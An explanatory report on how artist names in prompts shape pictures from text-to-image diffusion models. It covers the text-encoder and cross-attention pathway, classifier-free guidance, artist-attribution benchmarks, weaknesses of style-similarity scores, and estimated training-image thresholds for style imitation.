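# How artist names act in text-to-image models, and why the mechanism is not yet understood

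## How a name in a prompt reaches the picture

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Anyone can download the weights of some of these models, including Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL, and FLUX. Users often add an artist's name to the prompt, which can change the picture's brushwork, colours and layout, and sometimes what it shows. The models learn to associate names with these features by training on enormous numbers of captioned images.

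Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, a software toolkit for examining image models from the inside, still call the mechanisms behind the effects of small prompt changes poorly understood, even though every calculation an open model makes between the typed name and the finished image is public. The description below follows those calculations in version 1 of Stable Diffusion for the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh". It uses an open model because work that needs a model's internal representations can only use open ones, as Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) point out for their own experiments in *The Cow of Rembrandt*.

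### From words to vectors

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed dictionary, and replaces each with its index number. Common words usually stay whole and rarer ones break into pieces, so an artist's name often takes several tokens. Suppose here that each of the eight words is one token. The tokeniser adds a start token and an end token, then pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77 tokens.

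The next stage is the text encoder, which turns the tokens into vectors the image network can use. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with their captions. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe its steps in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Each token's index number retrieves a vector of 768 numbers from a lookup table, and at this point "Gogh" gets the same vector whatever the rest of the prompt contains. A transformer then reworks the vectors. It has twelve blocks, each with a self-attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*). The output is a table of 77 vectors, called the prompt's embedding.

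In CLIP, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at "house" is therefore the same as it would be if the prompt had stopped there, and it contains nothing about Van Gogh. The vector at "Van" would be the same if the next word were "Dyck". The vector at "Gogh" is the first that can carry the full name. The name can then spread to the end token and all the padding because, as Yu and colleagues note, the encoder does not block the padding from drawing on the words. In total, 69 of the 77 vectors could carry the complete name. If the prompt had been "a Van Gogh painting of a house", the vector at "house" could have carried it too.

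Yu and colleagues blanked out vectors and looked at the resulting pictures. Removing any single word's vector left the overall content in place, and only the start token was indispensable. The vectors for the words mattered more than those for the padding, and padding mattered less the further it was from the words. Their example pictures show that information about a prompt is spread over many vectors, but not how much of the information about an artist's name is in each.

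### From vectors to a picture

Stable Diffusion does most of its work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the compression shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each position. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, comes to 786,432 numbers; its latent has 16,384. (The prompt's embedding, at 77 times 768, has 59,136, so the text is by some way the larger of the two objects.)

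Generation begins with a latent full of random noise. A second network, the denoiser, estimates the noise in it, and a sampling rule removes part of that noise. The denoiser here is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that passes the latent through coarser and coarser grids, then back up to the original size. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in it: residual layers, self-attention layers that exchange information between image positions, and cross-attention layers.

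Cross-attention is where the prompt comes in. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, define it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Learned matrices produce a query Q for each position on the image grid, and a key K and a value V for each of the 77 text vectors. For a position in what will become the sky, the layer multiplies the query by each of the 77 keys, which gives 77 scores. It divides these by the square root of d, the length of a key, to keep them in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives the average of the 77 values under those weights. If "Gogh" has a weight of 0.3, its value vector makes up three tenths of that average. The textbook *Principles and Practice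 of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the output as a linear combination of projected text embeddings, weighted by how well they correlate with the image features. Each layer does this several times in parallel, using different matrices for each repetition, or "head".

The embedding and the matrices stay the same throughout the generation of a picture, so in any one head the name supplies the same value vector to every position on the grid at every step. Only the weight varies. The vector is fixed before the picture contains a window, so it cannot literally specify how a stroke curls around the window frame. Other layers have to work that out from the vector and from what is already on the grid. They can also carry the name's influence to positions that gave the name hardly any weight. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how much of the style the vector already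 determines and how much the later layers add.

The cycle then repeats. CompVis used 50 steps in its evaluations of the model. Each step runs the same U-Net with the same weights on a slightly cleaner latent, with the step number as an extra input. A decoder then converts the final latent into pixels in a single pass. The decoder receives no text, so everything the name contributes to the picture must already be in the latent's 16,384 numbers.

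### What training rewards

The denoiser learned all this from one objective. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Training takes an image and its caption y, compresses the image to a latent, picks a step t at random, and adds the corresponding amount of random noise ε to produce the noisy latent z_t. The denoiser ε_θ takes z_t, t and the encoded caption τ(y), and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over images, noise and steps. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

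This formula has no term for style or content, and nothing in it marks a name as a name. A caption such as "Wheatfield with Crows, Vincent van Gogh" is a string of tokens, and the artist's name matters only to the extent that it helps the network estimate the noise. Associating the name with thick paint would help, but so would associating it with anything else that regularly appears in images with that caption: cypresses, sunflowers, a gilt frame, or the flat lighting of a museum photograph. Ferrara and colleagues note that computer vision has traditionally treated content and style as independent, while diffusion models get no explicit guidance about the distinction during training. A network might still learn to separate them if that were an efficient way to estimate noise, but finding out requires examining the network.

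Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion instead used a pretrained CLIP text encoder and kept it fixed, so training the denoiser could change how the image network used the vector for "Gogh", but not the vector itself. Because CLIP had been trained to match captions with images, that vector may have contained some information about what Van Gogh's paintings look like before the denoiser's training began.

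### How guidance magnifies the name

With the procedure as described so far, the prompt's hold on the picture would be rather weak. Nearly all models of this family strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the caption is now and then missing (10 per cent of the time for the Stable Diffusion version on CompVis's card), so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the sampler obtains both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

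$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

Here s is the guidance scale, which CompVis's example code sets to 7.5. Suppose the estimate for one of the 16,384 numbers is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it. Guidance combines them to give 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50, which increases the prompt's effect on the estimate from 0.04 to 0.30.

The 0.04 in this calculation is the effect of the whole prompt, including "a house". To isolate the name's effect, suppose that "a house" alone would have given 0.23. Its guided value would be 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.03 = 0.425, compared with 0.50 with the name. The name makes a difference of 0.01 before guidance and 0.075 after it, so guidance also multiplies the name's contribution by 7.5. This holds for one step from the same latent. After that, the two runs have different latents and each step builds on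 the last, so the difference between the pictures no longer follows any simple multiple.

Papers use two conventions for the guidance scale. The formula above agrees with *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google's model Imagen. In this convention, a weight of 1 means no guidance. Ho and Salimans, like Basu and colleagues, use 0 for no guidance, so a weight of 7.5 in the formula above would be 6.5 in their papers. The whole operation takes a few lines of code. The loop in *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a Calvin University course notebook, duplicates the latent, runs the U-Net once on both copies and splits the result into the two estimates.

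Saharia and colleagues found that higher guidance weights bring the image closer to the text but also produce oversaturated, unnatural pictures. Ho and Salimans describe guidance as trading variety for quality. They illustrate this with a toy example of three overlapping classes of points, where stronger guidance pushes each class away from the other two and packs it into a smaller region. Neither paper is about artists, and the toy example doesn't test whether this effect explains why a generated Van Gogh often looks more like Van Gogh than most of his paintings do. But any measurement of a name's effect at a guidance scale of 7.5 includes both the model's response to the name and the amplification that guidance adds.

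### What newer models do differently

SDXL kept the basic design but made the U-Net three times as large and added a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023). Like Imagen before it, SDXL also takes in a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. A name can therefore reach the image network without passing through cross-attention, and an experiment that looks only at cross-attention will miss this second route.

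A bigger change is the kind of text encoder. Imagen used T5, a language model trained only on text. Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging T5 improved the pictures more than enlarging the image network did. Human raters also preferred the results with T5 to those with CLIP on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, though the two encoders did about equally well on simpler captions. DrawBench mostly tests things like colours, counts and spatial relations, so this is weak evidence about artists. T5's vector for "Gogh" can reflect what people write about him, including "impasto" and "swirling", but the link from those words to actual paint has to come from training the image network. The one-way rule also doesn't apply to T5's encoder, where every position can draw on the entire prompt, so in "a house in the style of Van Gogh" the vector at "house" can take up something of the name.

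The denoiser has changed too. *DiTailed* (2026) describes the move from the U-Net to the diffusion transformer, which drops the U-Net's convolutional structure, and then to the multimodal diffusion transformer, which models text and image jointly. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, introduced the multimodal design and scaled it up to 8 billion parameters. FLUX also uses it. In these models, text tokens and patches of the latent share one attention operation, called joint attention. Image patches still take in information from the text, but text tokens also take in information from the image. The vector for "Gogh" therefore changes from layer to layer and depends on the half-finished picture, so the earlier statement that a name supplies one fixed value vector throughout no longer applies. A finding about where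 names act in a U-Net may have no counterpart in these models.

The training objective has changed less than the architecture. Both models use rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line. *ConceptAttention* (2025) gives the loss, which is again a weighted squared difference between true and estimated noise, with no term for style.

### What would count as an answer

Someone who asks how an artist's name works may want a description of the model's behaviour: how adding the name to a prompt changes the pictures, how strongly, and for which artists. Researchers can answer this by comparing enough pictures made with and without the name, and they don't need access to the inside of the model.

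Basu and colleagues ask "how and where" a model stores knowledge about visual attributes such as style. Much of their answer is a list of layers, which they found by causal tracing, a method that corrupts the name's embedding and then restores one layer at a time from an uncorrupted run. The list narrows the search for the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether a given layer computes the style, passes it along, or only needs to be intact for something else to function.

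An explanation of the mechanism would specify what the network computes, from which inputs, and how the result affects the picture. In an invented example, a certain layer gives the name's value vector a high weight at positions that already resemble sky, then combines this vector with the direction of nearby edges. The result shifts the noise estimate so that long curved ridges survive the denoising. Replacing the vector with Monet's breaks the ridges into dabs but leaves the sky where it was. An experiment could disprove any part of this explanation. No published account found so far gives a tested explanation of this kind, from the typed name to the finished image.

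A complete printout of the model's arithmetic would contain every cause, but it would not explain how a name acts, because nobody could use it to predict what happens with the next artist. Prakash and colleagues observe that the search is also wider than in a language model, because an intervention can target the text encoder, the decoder, or the denoiser at any of its steps. A layer that matters at step 5 may be irrelevant at step 45. From here on, this report focuses on the mechanism and treats behaviour and locations as evidence for or against a proposed one.

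## What artist names do to pictures, and how the effect is measured

Users of the early models tried out artists' names and shared the results. *Image Synthesis Style Studies* (2022) is a public database of such trials, covering Stable Diffusion and Disco Diffusion, an earlier system that uses CLIP to steer its pictures. For each artist's name or other style word, it provides sample pictures and records whether the model recognised it as "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". So by August 2022 users already knew that some names worked and others did little. However, a name can change a picture without making it look like the artist's work, and a single verdict doesn't separate these two effects.

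*Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (Witteveen and Andrews, 2022) measured how much an artist's name changes a picture. The study generated more than 15,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion and fixed the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, so that any difference between two pictures came from the prompt. On a similarity scale where higher means more alike, pictures scored 0.664 against the original when an adjective or similar descriptor was added to the prompt, 0.512 when a noun was added and 0.465 when an artist's name was added. On a second image measure, nouns changed the picture slightly more than names did. On both measures, an artist's name changed the picture about as much as a word that adds a new object.

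They also compared the prompts' CLIP embeddings, where a name made much less difference than a noun. The similarity to the original prompt was 0.627 for names and 0.200 for nouns, so for names, a modest change in the text vectors went with a large change in the picture. This is only weak evidence that the image network supplies the rest of the change, because the comparison lumps all 77 vectors together, including padding.

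Witteveen and Andrews found that in portraits of "a beautiful woman", the artist's name could determine the medium (photograph, oil, watercolour), the palette, and often the apparent race of the sitter, as well as the brushwork.

### Recognising the name from the picture

If an artist's name changes pictures in a consistent way, a classifier should be able to identify the name in the prompt from the picture alone. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task, with 1.95 million images and 110 artists popular among Stable Diffusion users. The researchers made most of the images by inserting every name into the same set of prompts, so a classifier can't succeed just by learning which subjects, such as castles or portraits, users tend to request with each name.

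The benchmark varies four things:

- **Artists.** Methods train on 100 artists and also face ten new ones.
- **Prompts.** Simple prompts have the form "A picture of [content] in the style of [artist]". Complex ones come from real Midjourney users and often contain other style words, such as "hyper realistic".
- **Image models.** The pictures come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ (a diffusion transformer) and Midjourney, a closed commercial model.
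- **Number of names.** Some SDXL prompts contain two or three artists.

Before testing any classifier, Su and colleagues measured how much the artist's name changed each picture. They generated a second picture from the same seed and prompt without the name, then compared the CLIP image embeddings of the two. For SDXL, the average similarity was 0.571 with simple prompts and 0.738 with complex ones, so the name made less difference in a complex prompt. The other two open models showed the same pattern, and PixArt-Σ responded least to the name. Pictures from complex prompts also resembled the artist's real work less. The complex prompts were longer and included other style words, and either difference might explain this. The extra length could dilute the name's effect, or the other style words could pull the picture toward a different style.

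The methods under test work in rather different ways. CLIP and DINOv2 supply general-purpose image features, and the method picks the artist of the most similar reference picture. The two AbC methods do the same with features tuned to find training images that influenced an output. CSD, the Contrastive Style Descriptor, turns a picture into a vector of 768 numbers, and its training pulls together works that share a style label. The prototypical network learns to place a generated picture near the average of the artist's real works, which lets it handle a new artist from a few examples. An ordinary classifier chooses from its fixed list of 100 names. These are their accuracies on SDXL pictures with one name in the prompt, in per cent:

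| Method | 100 training artists, simple prompts | 100 training artists, complex prompts | Ten new artists, simple prompts | Ten new artists, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DINOv2 | 28.7 | 14.1 | 37.2 | 16.4 |
| AbC with DINO | 45.1 | 21.7 | 55.8 | 30.7 |
| AbC with CLIP | 48.1 | 20.3 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP | 53.4 | 22.8 | 78.5 | 35.3 |
| CSD | 66.4 | 30.1 | 84.6 | 44.4 |
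| Prototypical network | 74.9 | 40.3 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 76.4 | 40.7 | – | – |

Picking the right name out of 100 three times in four is a strong result, and it shows that artist names have a recognisable effect on pictures. The effect is much weaker with complex prompts, where it is hard to tell even whether the prompt contained any artist's name. The best accuracy on that task was 70.7 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for simple prompts and 50 per cent for guessing. On PixArt-Σ, the ordinary classifier's accuracy at identifying the artist fell to 41.9 per cent for simple prompts and 12.9 per cent for complex ones. It did better on Midjourney, at 57.6 per cent among 34 artists, but those pictures came from users' own prompts, where artist and subject can go together, so some of that score may come from recognising the subject.

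With simple prompts, which tend to make the style more pronounced, CSD scored 84.6 per cent on new artists against the prototypical network's 75.5, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. With complex prompts, the prototypical network scored higher. Su and colleagues attribute this to the training data. CSD trained on real art, so it does well when the generated picture looks like the artist's real work, which is more likely with simple prompts. The prototypical network trained on generated pictures, including many from complex prompts, so it could learn fainter cues that a real painting might not contain.

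A further comparison supports this explanation. When CSD matched SDXL's simple-prompt pictures to real works instead of other generated ones, its accuracy on the 100 artists dropped from 66.4 to 31.9 per cent. Some of that drop may reflect general differences between generated images and reproductions of real works. But accuracy on a given image model's pictures improved only when the training set included pictures from that same model. So what a name produces seems to be partly specific to the model, and any account of the mechanism has to explain SDXL's version of Van Gogh's style, which differs somewhat from his own.

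Prompts with several artists were the hardest. These were scored by mean average precision, which is higher when the right names come near the top of a ranked list of ten, so the scores aren't comparable with the accuracies above. For training artists and simple prompts, the prototypical network scored 77.6 with two names and 61.9 with three, while CSD scored 37.9 and 25.0. With two artists not used in training, CSD did no better than chance. Most of the methods had only seen single-artist pictures, which probably lowered their scores, but Su and colleagues also found that each extra name changes the picture less. With simple prompts, the similarity between pictures made with no name and with one name was 0.571. It was 0.711 between one name and two, and 0.782 between two and three.

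This effect has been described as dilution, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. The first artist name often turns a photograph-like picture into a painting, and adding more names can't make that change again.

Su and colleagues tried two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but left them out of the study because artist names often had little or no effect, even in simple prompts, and most of the pictures stayed photorealistic. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that the models might still produce a style if the prompt describes it in words. If so, the models lack the link from the name to the style but may still be able to produce the style itself.

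### Van Gogh and *The Starry Night*

These numbers don't show what the mark consists of. *Beyond Starry Night* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for specific features. The researchers gave four open models (FLUX.2 Klein, Qwen-Image, LongCat-Image and Hunyuan Image 3.0) 1,000 prompts for Van Gogh and 1,000 for the Chinese ink painter Qi Baishi. The prompts described a scene without mentioning a period of the artist's career or a typical motif. Three volunteers examined each picture, and a feature counted if at least two of them identified it.

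About 55 per cent of the Van Gogh pictures had a swirling sky like the one in *The Starry Night*, and about 52 per cent had a saturated blue and yellow palette whatever the scene. Heavy, uniform paint appeared in 26 per cent and unrequested cypresses in 17 per cent. About 45 per cent of the Qi Baishi pictures had a generic ink-painting background of mountains, pines or mist, which was the most common addition, and 23 per cent had unrequested calligraphy.

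How often this happens depends heavily on the test. In a second audit, with 358 Van Gogh prompts per model, the same four models produced the swirling sky in only 14 to 27 per cent of pictures and the blue and yellow palette in 5 to 13 per cent. Heavy paint stayed about as common as before. Xing and colleagues gave the models carefully written instructions in their main experiments, including warnings against replacing the requested subject, and this may explain some of the difference. Even so, around half of the pictures from each open model had at least one of the four features, as did 77 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

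The most direct evidence that the name overrides the scene comes from only two pictures, both made by one system. Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model describe real Van Gogh paintings, then generated new pictures from the descriptions. A system that combined Claude with GPT-Image-2 put *Starry Night* strokes and colours into a wheatfield and a snowy field, although neither original has them. The large counts come from the neutral prompts, which have no source painting to compare with.

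Telling the model to avoid such clichés helps only partly. The group's own system, Atelier, lists them and instructs the image model to leave them out, but at least one still appeared in 32 per cent of its pictures with open models and 52 per cent with closed ones. The group attributes the difference to stronger built-in associations in the closed models, but those models also lack a separate input for things to leave out, so the instruction had to go into the main prompt.

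Given the training objective, we would expect skies and cypresses to appear even when the user didn't request them. They also make "style" harder to define, because a swirling sky is partly brushwork and partly subject matter, and either may raise a measure of Van Gogh's style.

### How researchers score style

The CLIP score is the easiest measure to compute. It compares the image's CLIP embedding with that of a text, so if the text describes only the scene, style can lower the score. For example, Xing and colleagues used 30 prompts for modern subjects, such as skyscrapers and laptops, in Van Gogh's style. Among the open systems, LongCat had the highest CLIP score, 0.3505, but was the furthest from real Van Goghs on a separate measure of style distance. Atelier had the lowest CLIP score, 0.3137, and the smallest style distance. Xing and colleagues explain that lighter stylisation leaves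 objects closer to their literal description.

Putting the artist's name into the text avoids that problem but creates another. If CLIP associates "Van Gogh" with swirling skies, that association can affect both the generator's input in Stable Diffusion 1 and the score, so a picture can score well for reproducing CLIP's associations with the artist's name.

Classifiers have a related weakness, because they learn anything that separates one name's pictures from another's. Su and colleagues used the same prompts for every artist, which removes differences in the subjects that users choose but not in the subjects that the name itself adds. A classifier could therefore recognize Van Gogh's name nearly every time from cypresses in the pictures, without using the brushwork.

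People can be asked about skies and brushstrokes separately, as in the *Starry Night* audit. Asking for an overall preference reveals less about style, but the answers may be fairly stable. In a blind ranking by Xing and colleagues, ten art-trained non-specialists and five experts put Atelier first at almost the same rate (42 and 41 per cent). That study covers only two artists, however. An experiment that intervenes on dozens of layers for a hundred artists would require too many human ratings, so it needs an automatic score.

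### Where the CSD score fails

That score is usually CSD. Researchers take the cosine similarity between a picture's CSD vector and the vector of each of a set of the artist's real works, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and average the results. They treat the average as a measure of how much the picture has the artist's style. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses real paintings to test whether the score can be interpreted this way.

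The test used 1,799 public-domain works by 91 artists. For each artist k it computes

$$g_k = w_k - c_k$$

where w is the median similarity between two works by that artist, and c is the median similarity between that artist's works and those of the closest other artist. If g is negative, a typical pair of the artist's own works scores lower than a typical pair that mixes the two artists. Delacroix is an example: his works have a median similarity of 0.372 with each other and 0.455 with Goya's, which gives a gap of −0.083.

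The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. Most of these cases are uncertain because there were only 11 to 27 works per artist, and only Delacroix and the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai had 95 per cent intervals entirely below zero. The total was more stable, ranging from 16 to 28 artists when Frochte resampled the works. In a larger public collection of 39,530 works by 128 artists, 19 gaps were negative, 11 of them clearly. Averaging over all of an artist's reference works, as evaluations normally do, reduced the original 23 negative gaps to 15.

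The failures mostly involve artists from the same tradition, such as the Russian landscape painters Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin. CSD's training separates artists, but it doesn't specifically reward separating close neighbours. Goya causes failures for another reason. His works form a tight cluster close to many other artists' works, so he is the nearest neighbour of several painters whose own works are more spread out. CLIP, DINOv2 and a fourth image model, SigLIP, had similar failures, so switching features wouldn't solve the problem.

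Frochte proposes running the gap test on the reference works first and using plain similarity only for artists who pass. For the rest, the suggested correction is CSLS, a method from machine translation:

$$\text{CSLS}(x,A)=2\,s(x,A)-r(x)-\bar r(A)$$

Here s is the average similarity between picture x and the works A of one artist, r(x) is the average similarity of x to its nearest neighbours, and the last term is the average of r over the artist's works. The subtraction lowers scores in crowded regions such as Goya's, and it reduced the number of failures from 15 to four. For the remaining four, Frochte recommends comparison by people, or making claims about the movement rather than the artist.

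CSLS improves modestly on plain CSD similarity where it matters most, in telling apart artists who are close neighbours. Given one pair of works by the same artist and one pair by two different artists, plain CSD similarity ranks the same-artist pair higher 88 per cent of the time, and CSLS does so 90 per cent of the time. When the two different artists are close neighbours, the figures fall to 70 per cent for CSD and 74 per cent for CSLS.

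### How a bad score could hide or create a mechanism

Frochte also generated 66 pictures per artist with FLUX.1-dev, using prompts of the form "[subject], art by [artist]", and checked which of the 91 artists each picture matched best. The named artist was the best match in 56 per cent of the pictures for the printmaker Tōshūsai Sharaku and 53 per cent for Georges de La Tour, so FLUX.1-dev does respond to some names. For the American landscape painter Frederic Church the figure was 26 per cent, but he was among the top five matches in 88 per cent, which suggests that the name led to the right tradition more reliably than to the right painter. Van Gogh was the best match in one picture out of 66, and Monet, Klimt, Velázquez, Leighton and Levitan in none.

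Frochte attributes the low scores of the last six names in FLUX to the prompts. But the real works of at least four of the six artists (Klimt, Velázquez, Leighton and Levitan) also fail the gap test, so low scores for those four could come from the name having little effect, from the measure or from both.

A follow-up experiment shows that a zero result can be misleading. Frochte trained LoRAs, which are small add-ons to FLUX, on real works by individual artists. In Frochte's judgement, the example pictures show the artists' palettes, composition and brushwork. Yet only five of 60 Levitan pictures scored closer to Levitan than to Shishkin, and none had Levitan as its best match. So if a researcher withholds Levitan's name from one layer of an image network and the CSD score barely changes, the layer may be irrelevant to the style, or it may strongly affect the style in ways the score doesn't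 measure.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. An intervention that only makes pictures darker and more tonal could raise their similarity to Goya, and the layer responsible would then look like the place where the model keeps Goya's style. Corrected scores carry this risk too. Rescoring the same pictures with CSLS raised the share of pictures made from Kyōsai's name alone that scored closer to him than to Sharaku from none to 55 per cent, a rise Frochte dismisses as an artefact. For Sharaku's name, the correct share fell from 100 to 58 per cent.

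### The facts to be explained

Some of the findings hold up across different measures or come from direct inspection of the pictures. Any proposed mechanism has to account for these, with the last one on weaker evidence than the others:

1. An artist's name can change a picture's subject, medium and composition as well as its colours and brushwork.
2. The strength of the effect varies with the artist and the model, and many names do little in some newer models.
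3. A name makes less difference in a complex prompt, and each additional name makes less difference than the one before.
4. Pictures made with the same name share a recognisable look, but it varies between models and only partly matches the artist's real work.
5. Names bring in famous motifs and palettes that the prompt didn't request, and instructions to avoid them work only in part.
6. Some names seem to lead to the artist's tradition more reliably than to the artist.

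## The view that the number of training images explains the effect

Some names change pictures far more than others, and the simplest explanation is that the model was trained on more pictures captioned with the influential names. A name that appears in 200,000 captions can help the network estimate noise at many training steps, so the weights come to reflect what those pictures have in common, but a name that appears in three captions out of two billion hardly affects the loss.

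On this view, the training data explains the effect, and the layers of the network are just where training happened to put the result. This fits several of the facts above. Unrequested cypresses appear because they are in the training pictures. Names would do little in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX if the developers had filtered the training data, as Su and colleagues suggest. The view also predicts that imitation should increase with the number of training pictures by an artist, which anyone with the model and its training set can check.

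### Finding a threshold without retraining

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, tested this prediction on artists and on human faces. They wanted to find the imitation threshold, which is the smallest number of training images at which a model can reproduce an artist's style recognisably. In slightly simplified notation, the threshold for artist j is

$$T_j=\min\{\,k : I_j(M_k^{\,j}(p_j))=1\,\}$$

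Here M is a model whose training set contains exactly k images of the artist's work, p is a prompt with the artist's name, and I is 1 if the style is recognisable in the result and 0 if it isn't. Measuring this directly would require training a new model for each k. Verma and colleagues estimate that even with an efficient search, this would cost $10 million for counts up to 100,000.

They used finished models and compared many artists instead. If a model can't imitate artists with 50 training pictures but can imitate artists with 500, the threshold is presumably somewhere in between. They collected 400 classical and 400 modern artists, with picture counts ranging from zero to many thousands.

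To count an artist's images, the researchers searched the captions of the whole training set for the name and downloaded up to 100,000 matching images. A caption can mention an artist when the image doesn't show any of the artist's work, so they used the CSD style descriptor to compare each image with up to ten reference works, and kept the image if it was similar enough to at least one of them. Across faces and artists, only about 60 per cent of the images passed this kind of check. For names with more than 100,000 matches, they scaled up the result. For example, if 200,000 captions contained a name and 60 per cent of the sample passed, they would count 120,000 images.

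Next, they generated 1,000 pictures per artist, 200 for each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X" and "A sketch in the style of X". The imitation score is the average CSD similarity between these pictures and the artist's ten most similar training images.

Finally, they sorted the artists from lowest to highest count and applied PELT, a standard algorithm that finds the points where the average of a sequence changes. They took the first such point as the estimated threshold. They repeated this on 1,000 random subsets of the artists and reported the mean threshold.

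### A few hundred images

All four models trained on versions of LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The thresholds for art styles were:

| Model | Training data | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M (400 million images) | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION2B-en (2.3 billion) | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION2B-en (2.3 billion) | 302 | 212 |
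| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B (5.85 billion) | 330 | 292 |

The study's headline range is 200 to 700 images, but the upper part of it comes from faces, whose thresholds go up to 626. (An earlier draft gave the range as 200 to 600.)

These are tiny fractions of the data. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, 304 images is about one in every 7.6 million training images. The oldest model, trained on far less data, needed roughly eight times that share but only 1.4 times as many images. This suggests that the absolute number matters more than the share, but the evidence is weak because the models also differ in other ways.

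The paper gives the classical threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 as 304 ± 2 in one place and 304 ± 56 in another. These figures would be consistent if 56 were the standard deviation across the 1,000 subsets and 2 were the standard error of their mean, since 56 divided by the square root of 1,000 is about 1.8. In that case, 56 is the better guide to how much the threshold depends on which artists are in the list.

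The threshold also depends on the method. In the earlier draft, the threshold for the same model was 112 images for classical artists and 198 for modern ones. The classical figure nearly tripled in the later version while the modern one barely changed, so classical artists went from needing fewer images than modern artists to needing more. The draft compared generated pictures with all of an artist's training images, while the later version used only the ten most similar, which may explain some of the change. "A few hundred" is a fair reading of the evidence, but a legal or scientific argument shouldn't rest on the difference between 200 and 300.

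There may not be a sharp threshold. PELT can also divide a gradual rise into steps, and the artists with the most images, far above the estimated threshold, have the highest scores in the study.

### Are the artists comparable?

The method assumes that if the model had seen 500 images by an artist instead of 50, it would imitate that artist as well as it imitates others with 500. This is why Verma and colleagues say their estimate applies to art styles in general and can't give a threshold for Van Gogh in particular.

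They checked the assumption by comparing artists whose counts differ by fewer than ten. In the draft, the average difference in score was −0.0088 for classical artists and −0.0013 for modern ones. But these are signed differences, so a pair that differs by +0.3 and another that differs by −0.3 average to zero. The test therefore shows that scores change little on average when the count differs by a few images, but not that two artists with the same count get similar scores.

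Some artists' styles probably take more training images to learn than others. It would be surprising if Mondrian's grids took as many as a portraitist's handling of skin, and the study's results differ between groups. With Stable Diffusion 1.1, the threshold is 304 images for classical artists and 208 for modern ones.

The researchers suggest that politicians' faces have lower thresholds than celebrities' because more of the politicians' training photographs show one person alone. The same could apply to paintings, since a clean reproduction probably teaches a model more than a photograph of a gallery wall does, but the estimate counts every image equally.

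It also assumes that other artists' pictures have no effect on an artist's score. Verma and colleagues defend this on the grounds that CSD distinguishes artists accurately. Frochte's tests cast doubt on its accuracy for artists with similar styles, and even a perfect descriptor couldn't show which pictures the model learned a style from. The LAION2B-en counts are 1,230 images for Levitan and 1,472 for Shishkin. If the model learned Russian landscape painting from both, neither count measures how many images it needed to imitate one of them.

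### Are the counts right?

Many of the links in LAION no longer work, and the researchers could retrieve only 74 per cent of the images they looked for. For artists with fewer than 100,000 matches, they seem to have counted only the images they retrieved, without correcting for the missing ones. If so, a threshold of 304 images could correspond to about 410 in the original training set.

Aliases are harder to deal with. The French painter Gustav Adolf Mossa has only 19 images under his full name but a high imitation score. Verma and colleagues attribute this to his also being known as "Mossa", a name with 15,850 images. That is more than Manet's 14,620, so the figure may well include other people and things called Mossa. They also describe looking for aliases when an artist's score was surprisingly high for the number of images. Checking only those artists tends to remove the exceptions that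 would be evidence against a threshold.

### Is the score valid?

An art expert rated generated pictures for 20 artists, half below the threshold and half above. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the imitation scores and agreed with the threshold in 95 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that imitation increases with the number of training images, although it comes from one person. It is weaker evidence for the exact threshold, because any value between 100 and 1,000 would separate an artist with 20 images from one with 20,000.

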